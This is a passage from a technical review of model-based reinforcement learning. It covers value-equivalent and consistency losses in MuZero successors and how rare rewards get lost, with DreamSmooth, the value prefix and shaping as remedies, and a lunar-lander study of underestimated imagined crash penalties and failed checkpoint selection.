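They also proved that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic latent model can be enough in a random environment. The model only has to predict a latent state with the right expected value, such as state C in the earlier example. An earlier paper, *λ-models* (2023), calls this a unique advantage of value-based losses, because agents such as Dreamer model the whole distribution of next states and so need a random model. The paper also points out that almost all common benchmarks are deterministic, which may explain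 why the flaw attracted little attention.

In Voelcker and colleagues' experiments, the size of the problem depended on the task. Across 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, the corrected loss gave the lowest value errors except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models were random at the start of training. The correction clearly improved a MuZero-style agent with a random model on simulated humanoids, but made less difference on simulated dogs. Random models beat deterministic ones on the dogs even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because they make it harder for the critic to exploit errors in the model.

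### A target for the latent state itself

Rewards, values and policies provide little information about the environment until the agent has received some reward. Many successors of MuZero therefore add a consistency loss like DeepMDP's, with a stop-gradient on the encoding of the real next observation. This loss gives every component of the latent state a target at every step, so the model can learn the environment's dynamics before the value function is accurate. It also trains the unrolled states, which the reward head takes as input during search, to stay close to encodings of real observations.

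EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), added a consistency loss to MuZero. With about two hours of play per game, it reached a mean of 190 per cent and a median of 116 per cent of human performance on the 26 games of Atari 100K. In 2021, no other agent had exceeded human performance on both measures with so little data. Its median is well above that of DreamerV3 with HarmonyDream, so an agent doesn't need reconstruction to learn quickly. EfficientZero also predicts summed rewards instead of single ones, so we can't tell from its score alone how much the consistency loss contributed.

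Other evidence suggests that the consistency loss can contribute a lot. When Voelcker and colleagues trained agents without it, learning was stable with one of the value-based losses, but the agents needed the consistency loss to make any progress on the humanoid tasks.

The consistency loss can also conflict with the value loss. If the next state is random, the best deterministic prediction under squared error is the average of the possible encodings, and the value at that average may differ from the average value. Suppose A and B are equally likely, their encodings are 0 and 1, and the value function is 4 + 4z². The average of their values, 4 and 8, is 6, but the value at the average encoding, 0.5, is 5. The two always agree only if the value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant. A reward head that takes the averaged state as input has the same problem, since its prediction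 for a state halfway between a hit and a miss need not be half the reward.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) applied the combination of reward, value and consistency losses to continuous control. The agent has no decoder. It plans by optimising short action sequences in latent space, scoring them with the reward head and value function. With one set of hyperparameters, it outperformed earlier agents across 104 tasks. A single 317-million-parameter agent learned 80 tasks across different robot bodies and action spaces. The consistency loss trains TD-MPC2's latent state directly, even where rewards are rare, whereas in MuZero's board games the latent state is trained only through values and policies.

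The 2025 agent from Voelcker and colleagues belongs to the same line. It refines the actor's proposed action by planning, as in TD-MPC, but also trains its actor and critic partly in imagination. For half of each training batch, it replaces the real next state with the model's prediction of the state that would follow the current policy's action. A wrong prediction can then affect the learned values as well as the search, which brings the agent closer to Dreamer.

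### New levels and new tasks

DreamerV2's ablation left open whether a latent state generalises better when it doesn't depend only on past rewards. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested a related question on levels that the agent had never played. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose maps and backgrounds a program generates, and trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game. They then added one of three extra losses:

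- Reconstruction adds a penalty for the worst pixel to the usual image loss.
- Contrastive learning trains the model to tell frames that follow the current one from unrelated frames.
- Self-prediction trains the model to predict its own later latent states, much like a consistency loss, with targets from a separate target network.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
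| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

The maximum score in each game is 1. The agent in the second row learns a MuZero-like model but doesn't plan with it, so the gain from 0.36 to 0.45 suggests that predicting task quantities several steps ahead improves the representation. The extra losses raised the score by up to another 0.14. The top scores were the best published on Procgen in 2021, although most rows use only three seeds.

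The extra losses improved generalization as well as speeding up learning. Anand and colleagues found that among agents with the same score on the training levels, those with self-supervision generally did better on unseen levels. With only 10 training levels, however, the contrastive loss barely helped, and the large gains appeared with 100 or more. A model that has to predict everything in a few levels can learn details of those levels that are of little use elsewhere.

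New levels keep the same reward as the training levels, so the reward head only has to predict it in new surroundings. Anand and colleagues also tested agents on new rewards. They trained the agents on 10 or 45 of Meta-world's robot-arm tasks, then tested them on others without further training.

| Training set | MuZero, new tasks | With reconstruction, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 26.5% | 25.0% |
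| 45 tasks | 17.7% | 18.5% |

Reconstruction made no clear difference here. When the agents trained further on the new tasks, those with reconstruction ended with somewhat higher success rates (97.5 against 94.1 per cent, and 81.7 against 76.7), but they performed no better over the whole period.

Anand and colleagues suggest that the task losses may make the latent state emphasise features that matter only in the training tasks. Reconstruction should reduce that problem, so the small effect suggests there are other obstacles. They also mention that the training data cover mainly what the old tasks required, and that the agent must still discover the new reward. Even if the latent state describes every object on the table, a reward head trained on opening drawers has no information about which object now matters.

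### Looking inside MuZero's latent state

Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct game frames from MuZero's latent state to find out what the state contains. A stop-gradient kept the decoder from changing the encoder. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoder could place the player's character precisely from the encoded state, but not from the state after the model had unrolled it five steps. When they trained the latent state on reconstruction as well, the character's position remained visible throughout the unroll.

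The comparison covers two games and a handful of images. It may exaggerate how much information was missing, because the separate decoder minimised mean squared error, which gives small objects little weight. But the same decoder reconstructed the character at the start of the unroll, so the dynamics model probably loses some of this information. Anand and colleagues were surprised, since a player's position should matter for reward and value. They suggest that even the dynamics needed for the task may be difficult to learn from rewards alone.

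In an earlier visualisation study, which He and colleagues cite, de Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's predicted transitions can diverge considerably from the real ones. This isn't necessarily an error, because MuZero's loss doesn't require an unrolled state to equal the encoding of the observation that followed, and two different latent states can produce the same reward, value and policy. The diagonal moves in the four-room model were harmless for this reason. To tell whether the reward head will be right, one therefore has to compare its predicted rewards with real ones, since neither a decoded image nor the distance between two latent states can show this.

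## DreamSmooth and rare rewards that the head misses

A reward head can fail before the agent plans anything. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared the predictions of trained DreamerV3 agents with the rewards they received in evaluation episodes. The head often predicted no reward at the step where a rare one arrived. The paper plots one episode from each of four environments, and in all four the head predicted 0 at moments when the agent had completed a task.

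The agents were acting on real observations in these episodes, so errors in imagination can't explain the gap. (A head can also recognise a reward on real states and lose it in imagination, which is why *Perception into Imagination* (2026) trains the head on unrolled states as well.)

A reward that the head misses is harder to correct than one it falsely predicts, because the agent can disprove a false prediction by trying to collect the reward. If the head predicts 0 for an open drawer, the actor gets no imagined reward for opening it. The agent then rarely opens the drawer and collects few examples that could correct the head.

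### Too few examples, or no exact moment

One reason the head misses these rewards is that they are rare. If a reward of 1 arrives once in 1,000 steps, a head that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001. DreamerV3's binned loss leaves similarly little room for improvement, because a head that gives the reward a probability of 0.001 at every step has an average loss of about 0.008. Rarity makes learning slow, since a batch of 1,000 steps contains about one example of the reward, but the correct prediction still has the lowest loss.

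The other cause is uncertain timing. A drawer may count as open once it passes a certain point, and the camera image may not show exactly when that happens. Suppose the latent state narrows the moment down to ten equally likely steps.

| Prediction | Expected squared error, summed over the ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1 at one of the steps, 0 at the others | 1.8 |
| 0 at every step | 1.0 |
| 0.1 at every step | 0.9 |

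A confident guess about when a reward will arrive usually produces two errors, because it predicts a reward at a step that has none and misses the reward at the step that has one. Lee and colleagues give this as the reason the head leaves out rare rewards. But if a reward of 1 is equally likely to arrive at any of ten steps, the best prediction is 0.1 at each step, which keeps the total at 1 and loses only the exact timing. An actor trained on those ten small rewards would still learn that opening the drawer is rewarded.

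Uncertain timing alone should therefore produce a low bump in the predictions, but the plots show zeros. Both causes probably contribute. The bump lowers the mean squared error over 1,000 steps only from 0.001 to 0.0009, and a head trained on few examples may never learn it.

Lee and colleagues tested whether rarity was the main problem by oversampling sequences that contained the rare rewards. This worked less well than DreamSmooth, which leaves the number of successes in the data unchanged, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

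### Spreading a reward over neighbouring steps

DreamSmooth changes the targets. After each episode, the agent smooths the recorded rewards over time and then stores them for training, which takes only a few extra lines of code. Each smoothed reward is a weighted average of the rewards around it:

smoothed r(t) = Σ f(i) · r(t + i), where the weights f(i) add up to 1.

The Gaussian variant uses a bell curve that reaches into the past and the future, and the uniform variant gives equal weight to every step in a window. The exponential variant looks only backwards:

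smoothed r(t) = α · smoothed r(t − 1) + (1 − α) · r(t).

The following example uses a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one step, cut off after two steps, and an exponential average with α = 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

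With the recorded rewards, predicting the 1 a step too late gives a squared error of 2, and predicting zero throughout gives 1. With the Gaussian targets, predicting the whole curve a step too late gives 0.13, and predicting zero throughout gives 0.29. Training on the Gaussian targets therefore favors predicting the reward even if the head can't predict its exact timestep.

The exponential average with α = 0.5 makes the two errors equal, at 0.33 each. The near miss has the smaller error only with a larger α, which spreads the reward over more steps.

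With squared error, smoothing lowers the loss for missing a rare reward entirely, rather than giving that reward more weight. This fits the oversampling result, because smoothing mainly addresses timing.

### Does the best policy stay the best?

Changing the rewards could change which behaviour is optimal. Lee and colleagues provide proofs on this point, and the exponential variant is the easiest case to follow. A reward of 1 at step t adds (1 − α) at that step, (1 − α) · α at the next, and so on. Its discounted total is

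γ^t · (1 − α) · (1 + αγ + α²γ² + …) = γ^t · (1 − α) / (1 − αγ).

The last fraction is the same for every reward. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it is 0.99, so all returns shrink by 1 per cent and their order stays the same. In the middle of an episode, the agent still receives parts of earlier rewards, but its next actions don't affect them. The optimal policy therefore doesn't change, provided the episode continues long enough after each reward. If success ends the episode, the final reward keeps only half of its value in this example, while earlier rewards keep nearly all of theirs.

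The Gaussian also multiplies every reward by the same factor when the return covers a whole episode and no reward lies close to the episode's start or end. But Dreamer judges a state by the rewards still to come, and the Gaussian moves part of each reward to earlier steps. With the weights above, a reward due at the next step has only 0.70 of its value left, while a reward due three steps from now has its full value, so waiting can look better than finishing.

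The head can also learn from recorded episodes to predict some reward for the states just before success. In imagination, the actor could then collect that reward by staying near the goal without completing the task. The exponential variant avoids this because it assigns no reward before success.

Smoothing penalties can also cause problems. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that smoothing helped in most of its environments but hurt performance in the most complex one. The paper attributes this to smoothed negative rewards, which drew the agent towards the states that produced them. It adds that smoothing too early in training can lead the agent to learn an inaccurate reward function, and that results improved when smoothing began after training had stabilised.

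### Better predictions and better scores

Smoothing made the rare rewards easier to predict in all four environments, but scores rose in only three.

| Environment | Reward prediction | Agent's score compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDesk, modified (a robot arm at a desk) | Better | Higher, with up to three times the task completion |
| Shadow Hand (a robot hand) | Better | Higher |
| Earthmoving (a digging machine) | Better | Higher |
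| Crafter | Better on 15 of 19 achievements | Tended to be lower |

Smoothing left performance about the same on the DeepMind Control Suite and Atari. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, solved the robot-hand task with smoothed rewards and failed without them, so the benefit is not limited to Dreamer's way of learning from imagined sequences.

The Crafter result is the most informative because better reward prediction didn't lead to better play. Lee and colleagues point to false positives, where the head predicts a reward at a step that has none. These can mislead the actor even when the head detects more of the real rewards. Suppose that in 1,000 steps with one real reward, the head's chance of detecting it rises from 50 to 90 per cent, but the head also predicts a reward at 1 per cent of the other steps. The actor then receives about ten false rewards for every real one.

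Crafter makes such errors likely because it rewards each achievement only once per episode. Collecting a second piece of wood looks much like collecting the first, so the head needs a record of the first to predict no reward for the second. A head with smoothed targets also learns to predict reward for the steps around the first collection, which makes the boundary between rewarded and unrewarded steps harder to learn. An agent that expects more reward for repeating an achievement has less reason to seek new ones. Lee and colleagues' count of 15 out of 19 doesn't show whether this is what lowered the score.

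### EfficientZero predicts the sum

EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, changes what the head has to predict rather than the recorded rewards. In the paper's example from Pong, the ball is flying towards the agent's side and the planned actions leave the paddle where it is. It is hard to predict the exact step at which the agent will lose the point, but easy to predict that it will lose the point within a few steps.

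MuZero's search adds up the predicted rewards along each path, so EfficientZero predicts their discounted sum, the value prefix, directly. A recurrent network takes the unrolled latent states in order and outputs the sum so far at each one, so every step of the unroll has a training target.

Suppose the agent will lose the point at step 3 or step 4 with equal probability. If we ignore the discount, the best predictions are as follows.

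| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Value prefix | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The single rewards are uncertain at steps 3 and 4, while the prefix is uncertain only at step 3. A head that learned the single rewards perfectly would give the same total of −1. The prefix helps when the head is imperfect, because separate errors at steps 3 and 4 can add up in the search, whereas the prefix head trains directly on the total.

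EfficientZero compared the two targets on the same 100,000 steps, collected with a half-trained Pong agent and split into training and validation sets. The single-reward head had lower losses on the training set, but the prefix head had a much smaller validation error after a five-step unroll. The single-reward head had evidently memorised the timing of particular points instead of learning something that generalised, though the test covered only one game.

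In the full ablation on Atari 100K, replacing the value prefix with single rewards lowered the mean score from 194 to 148 per cent of human performance and the median from 109 to 55. The drop in the median suggests that the prefix helps in many games. The scores don't support the researchers' claim that it matters more in games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, than in games with frequent ones, such as Qbert. Without the prefix, the Pong score fell only from 20.1 to 16.8, while the Qbert score fell from 13,782 to 6,360. Demon Attack, Asterix and Road Runner, where points come often, account for more than 60 per cent of the drop in the mean. The timing of frequent rewards can also be uncertain, so the results fit an explanation based on timing better than one based on rarity.

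*LightZero* (2023), a later benchmark, was less favourable to EfficientZero. It compared EfficientZero with a MuZero that had a consistency loss but predicted single rewards. EfficientZero did better in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout and about the same in the other games compared. It did significantly worse in some environments with sparse rewards.

The value prefix also covers at most five steps. EfficientZero trains the recurrent network on five-step unrolls, but the search can go deeper, so the agent resets the network's memory and starts a new sum every five steps. If the reward's timing is uncertain near a reset, the head again has to predict which side of the reset the reward falls on.

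### Making rare successes count for more

Recent world-model agents often address rarity by changing how much each example contributes to training. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) groups episodes by their total reward and weights the model's loss by the inverse square root of each group's frequency. If 1 per cent of episodes are wins, a win gets a weight of 10 and any other episode a weight of about 1, so wins supply roughly 9 per cent of the weighted training signal. The same rule helps later in training, when the agent wins most episodes and losses are rare.

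Such weights speed up learning about rare rewards, but they also make the head predict too much reward when the latent state doesn't determine whether a reward will come. Suppose a situation leads to a reward of 1 only 1 per cent of the time, always in winning episodes. The correct prediction is 0.01, but training with the weights above moves it to about 0.09.

*WMPO* (2025) detects success with a classifier trained separately from the world model. The classifier is trained on short video clips, with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful clips in each batch, and an imagined attempt counts as a success if any clip in it scores above a threshold. Choosing the threshold through validation tests can compensate for the artificial balance. Uncertain timing matters little because the classifier only has to detect that the robot succeeded at some point, without placing the reward at an exact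 step.

*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) keeps the joint training but more often replays sequences with high returns or large errors in reconstruction or value. It also gives the agent a bonus where several world models disagree about the reward. The agent learned faster than DreamerV3, particularly with sparse rewards, although the bonus may account for part of the improvement.

### When a correct prediction is still no help

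In many robot tasks the only reward is a 1 for success, and the agent almost never succeeds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, tried Gaussian smoothing on such tasks with MoDem, an agent that starts from a few demonstrations, and found no significant gain. They note that DreamSmooth's usual tasks combine frequent small rewards with large ones for completing a stage, so the agent makes progress and reaches successes that can be smoothed. Without the small rewards, smoothing only spreads a very rare signal more thinly. The comparison used a single smoothing width, and a narrower one might have done better.

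Even a perfect head gives the agent little guidance in these tasks, because the correct prediction is 0 almost everywhere. If the goal lies beyond TD-MPC2's planning horizon and the value function is still flat, every action sequence the agent samples scores about 0, so it refines a random selection of them.

Li and colleagues therefore train the head on a different target:

shaped reward = r + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

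The potential Φ is a number assigned to each state, and SLOPE takes it from a slowly updated copy of the agent's own value function. The shaped reward can therefore differ between two steps that both have a recorded reward of 0. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent is in a state with a value of 0.81. A step towards the goal leads to a state with a value of 0.9, so the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A step away leads to a state with a value of 0.729, so the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15.

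Shaping with any fixed Φ doesn't change the optimal policy. Along a path, each discounted potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent can't change. In SLOPE, Φ changes during training, so the guarantee applies to each version of Φ separately.

The shaped target also gives the encoder a useful reward gradient at many steps where the original target would be 0. On the ManiSkill3 robot tasks, SLOPE reached an average success rate of 92 per cent, compared with 55 for MoDem and 0 for TD-MPC2, which had no demonstrations. SLOPE also penalises underestimated values slightly more than overestimated ones, so that rare successes don't disappear in the average. When Li and colleagues tested shaping and this penalty separately on two difficult tasks, shaping accounted for much of the gain.

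The DreamerV3 version left the reward head and its targets unchanged and added the shaping term only to the imagined rewards that train the critic. The agent learned much faster on two Meta-world tasks with sparse rewards. The encoder's training was unchanged, so the gain must come from better guidance for the actor and critic and from the data the agent then collected.

Shaping still needs some initial success. If the agent has never seen a reward and its values are the same everywhere, the potential is flat and adds no guidance. SLOPE learned some fully sparse tasks without demonstrations, but most of its robot experiments used them.

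*Optimistic World Models* (2026) changes the dynamics model instead of the reward. An extra loss gently steers predicted transitions towards higher rewards, so the agent imagines success more often than it has experienced it, which gives it a reason to pursue the goal. This can help an agent that rarely reaches the goal, but it doesn't fix a reward head that predicts 0 when the agent does reach it.

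## A lunar lander whose imagined crashes cost too little

The reward heads in DreamSmooth's tests missed rare rewards even on real observations. In a Dreamer-type model of a simulated moon landing, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*) found a reward head that recognised a rare penalty on real observations but predicted only a fraction of it in imagination. For a recorded crash worth −100, the head predicted about −80 when the model was given the observation, but only −7 to −10 when the model had to imagine the 25 steps up to the crash.

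### The lander and its model

In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a small test environment, an agent must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. At each step it can fire the main engine, fire one of two side engines, or do nothing. It observes eight numbers: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt, the rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent gains reward as it gets closer to the pad, slows down and stays upright, and loses 0.3 points for each step it fires the main engine. It loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. An episode counts as a solution if its total reward is at least 200.

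Smolyanskiy and Shock trained their model on 872 episodes flown by humans, totaling 180,916 steps. As in DreamerV3, the latent state consists of a deterministic vector h and a stochastic vector z, which here have 256 and 16 numbers respectively. The current observation enters only through z, because the model computes h from the previous state and action.

The reward head takes all 272 numbers as input. Its loss is the squared error on the unscaled reward, so predicting 0 at a crash gives an error of 10,000. This training signal is much stronger than the one from DreamerV2's compressed Atari rewards, and it pushes both the head and the encoder to recognize crashes. But as in Dreamer, the reward loss applies only to posterior states.

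The lander's planner relies entirely on imagined rewards. At each real step it samples 384 action sequences of 25 steps, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and samples new sequences close to the best ones. After four rounds it carries out the first action and plans again. If the head predicts −7 to −10 for a crash, the crash lowers a sequence's total about as much as firing the main engine for 23 to 33 steps.

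### An error of the head or of the imagined state?

The same head makes both predictions for the same recorded crash. Only the latent state differs, so the comparison separates two sources of error. When the head reads the posterior state, which is computed using the observation, its prediction falls 20 points short of the true penalty. Using an imagined state instead adds another 70 to 73 points to the shortfall. Training the head longer on posterior states could remove at most the first 20 points.

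The comparison is imperfect because the head was trained only on posterior states, so it may predict the wrong reward for an imagined state that contains the crash in a slightly different form. The dynamics model would then have predicted the crash, and the error would come from the mismatch between the head and the imagined state.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found the same problem in a driving simulator. They trained a small network to detect obstacles from posterior states, froze it, and applied it to imagined states. They measured the probability that it scored a state with an obstacle higher than one without, where 0.5 is chance. This probability fell from 0.85 on posterior states to 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15.

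Kwon and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the two kinds of state would make accuracy drop only at the first step, but it kept falling. This isn't conclusive, because the mismatch could also grow with each step. A better test, which they also mention, is to retrain the detector on imagined states. If it then detects the obstacles, the imagined states did contain the information. The equivalent test for the lander is to train a second reward head on states imagined 25 steps ahead and see whether it detects the crashes.

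One advantage of the lander comparison is that Smolyanskiy and Shock could check each prediction against the reward recorded at that step. Kwon and colleagues had no obstacle labels for the imagined steps, so a lower score after 15 steps could be correct, because the car might have passed the obstacle by then.

In *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), which used four simulated movement tasks, predicted rewards were accurate when the model predicted one step ahead from a posterior state. They became systematically too high when it imagined up to 50 steps without observations. The head receives a prior state even in a one-step prediction, which suggests that a head trained on posterior states can predict rewards accurately from prior states. The errors seem to come from the length of the imagined sequence.

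Berger and colleagues also found that sequences that began in unusual states tended to drift back to regions of the latent space that were well covered by the training data. When most of that data comes from good behaviour, the drift makes imagined outcomes better than real ones. It could also explain the lander's missing crashes, since fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded steps end an episode. An imagined lander that drifts towards common states would keep flying, or settle on its legs, when the real one would hit the ground.

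Part of the overestimate in *Biased Dreams* may instead come from how the actions were tested. The policy chose its actions based on the imagined states, and Berger and colleagues then replayed those actions in the simulator, where the policy couldn't react if the robot began to fall. This doesn't apply to the lander's crashes, because the model imagined the consequences of recorded actions.

### Could −10 be an honest average?

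A small predicted penalty for a crash isn't necessarily wrong. The model may be uncertain only about the timing, as with the opening drawer in DreamSmooth. It could then spread the penalty over ten steps at −10 each, and this would barely affect planning.

The crash itself may also be uncertain. If similar situations end in a crash one time in ten, the expected reward is again −10. Anyone who looks only at the recorded crashes will see a predicted reward of −10 and an actual reward of −100 every time, even though the predictions were right on average.

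So the 70-point gap could in principle come from correct averaging, and two checks would show whether it does. The first is to add up the predicted rewards over the steps around each crash, to see whether the missing penalty has moved to neighbouring steps. The second is to collect all imagined states with a predicted reward near −10, whatever happened afterwards, and compare that prediction with their average recorded reward.

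Averaging may not explain everything. The head learns from posterior states, where the observation usually shows whether the lander crashed, and no loss trains it to average over imagined outcomes. The model also rolls forward using the mean of the prior for z instead of a random sample. As with the averaged states in MuZero-style models, the head's prediction for a state halfway between a crash and a safe flight need not be the average of the two rewards.

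Most of the uncertainty probably comes from the model rather than the environment. Wind is off by default in Gymnasium's environment, so the starting state and actions largely determine the next 25 steps. A prediction of −10 might be a reasonable summary of what this model has learned, but a better dynamics model could still predict the crash.

### Why the lander's reward is hard to predict

Smolyanskiy and Shock trained separate networks to predict the reward directly, without a world model, to find out how much of it could be predicted from the observations. The table gives the share of the reward's variance that each network explained.

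| Input | All steps | Without final steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation and action | 29% | 67% |
| The same, plus the next observation | 60% | 97% |

The next observation helps predict the reward because most of the reward is the change in a potential from one step to the next. The environment computes this potential from the lander's distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contacts. Distance and speed each have a weight of −100, so a lander that gets 0.02 units closer while its speed rises by 0.01 gains 2 points and loses 1. The current velocity gives a rough estimate of the change in distance, but the change in speed also depends on the engines and on contact with the ground.

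The final steps matter because their rewards are large. If each of the 872 episodes ended with a reward of 100 or −100, the final steps would make up 0.5 per cent of the data but add as much to the mean squared reward as a reward of about 7 on every step.

The final reward is a penalty or a bonus depending on whether the lander's body has struck the ground and whether the lander has come to rest. The simulator tracks both, but the observation includes neither and reports contact only for the legs. Even with a posterior state, the model therefore has to infer a crash from position, speed and tilt, which may be why the head predicts −80 rather than −100. After 25 imagined steps, small errors in those quantities can turn a crash into a landing, which changes the final reward by 200 points.

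Smolyanskiy and Shock ran the same test on a version of the Reacher task. The current observation and action explained 99.98 per cent of the variance in reward, so a reward head for this task doesn't need memory or hidden information.

### A head that reads only the stochastic part

Since the observation corrects only z, an obvious change is to give the reward head only z as input. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained two models this way. The planner's return was lower than with the full head and still collapsed late in training.

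The lower return is plausible because predicting the reward requires knowing the change since the last step, and h is the part of the latent state that carries the past. If the head can't read h, the 16 numbers in z must encode both the current situation and enough of the previous one, while the KL term penalises anything that makes them hard to predict.

The restriction also gives little protection in imagination, where the model has no observation and predicts z from h, so any error in h still reaches the head. Even real observations remove such errors slowly. When Smolyanskiy and Shock disturbed the latent state in directions that affect the predicted observations, 64 to 93 per cent of the error remained after ten steps with true observations.

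### Better losses, worse landings

The collapse first appeared in a run of 500 epochs. Smolyanskiy and Shock saved 100 checkpoints of the model during the run and used each one to plan 20 landings. The return, averaged over seven neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at 153 around epoch 310. After epoch 380 it fell sharply, to −55 at epoch 405.

Over the same period, the validation loss and the error of predictions several steps ahead both kept falling. Choosing the checkpoint by lowest validation loss would have selected epoch 470, where the planner's return was 79.

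These measures can miss the problem because they test the model on actions that the human pilots took. The planner compares 1,536 sequences at every step and picks the one with the highest predicted return. If the model wrongly predicts a high return for 1 per cent of them, its average error hardly changes, but the planner has about 15 bad sequences that it could pick. Policies trained on a fixed dataset can exploit errors in the same way.

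Underestimated crash penalties could plausibly lead to such plans, but that doesn't show they caused the collapse. The planner landed well with earlier checkpoints, so to explain the collapse, the underestimate would have to grow late in training, or the planner would have to start finding crashes it had previously avoided.

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that continued training modestly improved planning on other tasks, including pushing a block. Even on LunarLander, the collapse varied between runs with identical data and configuration. The run described above had also stopped at epoch 300 and resumed with its optimiser reset, so Smolyanskiy and Shock trained further models without interruption, and others with a deliberate reset.

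### 108 ways to miss a collapse

A warning that needs no test flights would be valuable, especially for a real machine. Smolyanskiy and Shock computed 27 measures from the models and the recorded data, including validation losses, errors in rewards imagined 25 steps ahead, and the dynamics model's sensitivity to small changes. They summarized each measure by its average over training, last value, largest fall from a peak and overall trend, for 108 summaries in total.

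With 108 candidates, about five would pass an ordinary 5 per cent significance test by luck. The researchers therefore used a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs to show how well the candidates do by chance. None passed, and the most promising one also failed on new runs.

This negative result covers only these 108 summaries and a modest number of training runs, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. None of the 27 measures isolates the reward predicted for crashes. Such a measure would be worth testing, since averaging can easily hide an error that occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of the steps.

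The researchers devised one of the measures, the Reward Observability Fraction (ROF). It is the share of the reward head's squared gradient that lies in directions of the latent state that the next few observations would reveal, according to a linear approximation of the model. The ROF depends on how the latent state is scaled. If the head weights two coordinates equally and observations reveal only the first, the ROF is 1/2, but stretching the first coordinate threefold lowers it to 1/10 without changing any prediction.

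An early version of the preprint presented the ROF as a way to choose checkpoints. In the first run, its rank correlation with the planner's return was −0.71, where −1 would mean that a lower ROF always goes with a higher return. Across eight runs, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.32. After Smolyanskiy and Shock corrected for scaling, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, all opposite in sign to the first run's original correlation. The researchers have withdrawn the claim that the ROF predicts how well the planner will do.

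### A good policy from the same model

The study is a preprint, and nearly all of its evidence comes from one small environment without images. Its withdrawn claim is also a reason to be cautious about any pattern that rests on a single run. The comparison of posterior and imagined crashes needs less support than that claim did, because it measures an error directly instead of predicting success. However, the size of that error could be quite different in another task.

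The same model was still good enough to train a successful policy. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained an actor and a critic entirely in imagination, starting from checkpoint 280 of the first run. The selected policy had a mean return of 189.5 on 100 new episodes. The best model-free policy reached 183.7 after about 11.8 million real steps, about 65 times as many as the 180,916 the world model needed.

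That ratio somewhat overstates the world model's advantage, because its data came from human pilots who already knew how to land, while the model-free agent started from scratch. A policy that copied the pilots' successful episodes trained in under a minute and matched the planner's mean return, though only when it sampled its actions instead of always taking the most likely one. The copying policy had one catastrophic episode in 20, and the planner had none.

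The ratio also leaves out the landings used to choose a policy. Each training run in imagination saved 20 policies, and testing each on 100 episodes takes 2,000 landings, more than twice as many as the dataset contains. The highest mean for checkpoint 280 in those tests was 217.5. The highest of 20 means tends to be too high because it partly reflects luck, so the 189.5 on new episodes is the better estimate.

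The policy could still learn to land despite the small penalty for imagined crashes, partly because its imagined sequences were shorter than the planner's. They lasted 15 steps, and each began after five real steps that had brought the latent state up to date. Some would have started close to a crash, leaving fewer steps for the model's predictions to go wrong before impact. The other rewards also discourage most crashes, since a lander that speeds up or tips over loses points well before it hits the ground.

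The policy with the mean return of 217.5 still failed badly in two of its 100 test episodes, where its return fell below −100. Its worst return was −179. Another policy, saved earlier in the same training run, averaged 191 with no return below −40.

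## MuZero's predictions for action sequences it rarely takes

MuZero's search evaluates actions that the agent never took. He et al. measured how well MuZero predicts rewards for those actions and how much the errors limit its planning.

They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Their settings table lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved each agent at several points in training, so they could also test a model on earlier and later versions of the agent's policy.

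### Adding up the rewards

For a given state and a sequence of h actions, He and colleagues compared the discounted sum of the true rewards r with the sum of the rewards r̂ that the model predicted:

error = | Σ γ^k · r(k) − Σ γ^k · r̂(k) |, with k running from 0 to h − 1.

If the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and the model predicts 1, 0.9 and 0.6, the undiscounted totals are 2 and 2.5, so the error is 0.5. He et al. call this the value prediction error, although calculating it doesn't involve MuZero's value head. The error depends on both the reward head and the dynamics model, because every predicted reward after the first is based on a latent state that the dynamics model predicted.

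The measure can understate prediction errors because an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. For a whole policy, He and colleagues also averaged the differences over many sequences before taking the absolute value, so errors in different sequences can cancel too.

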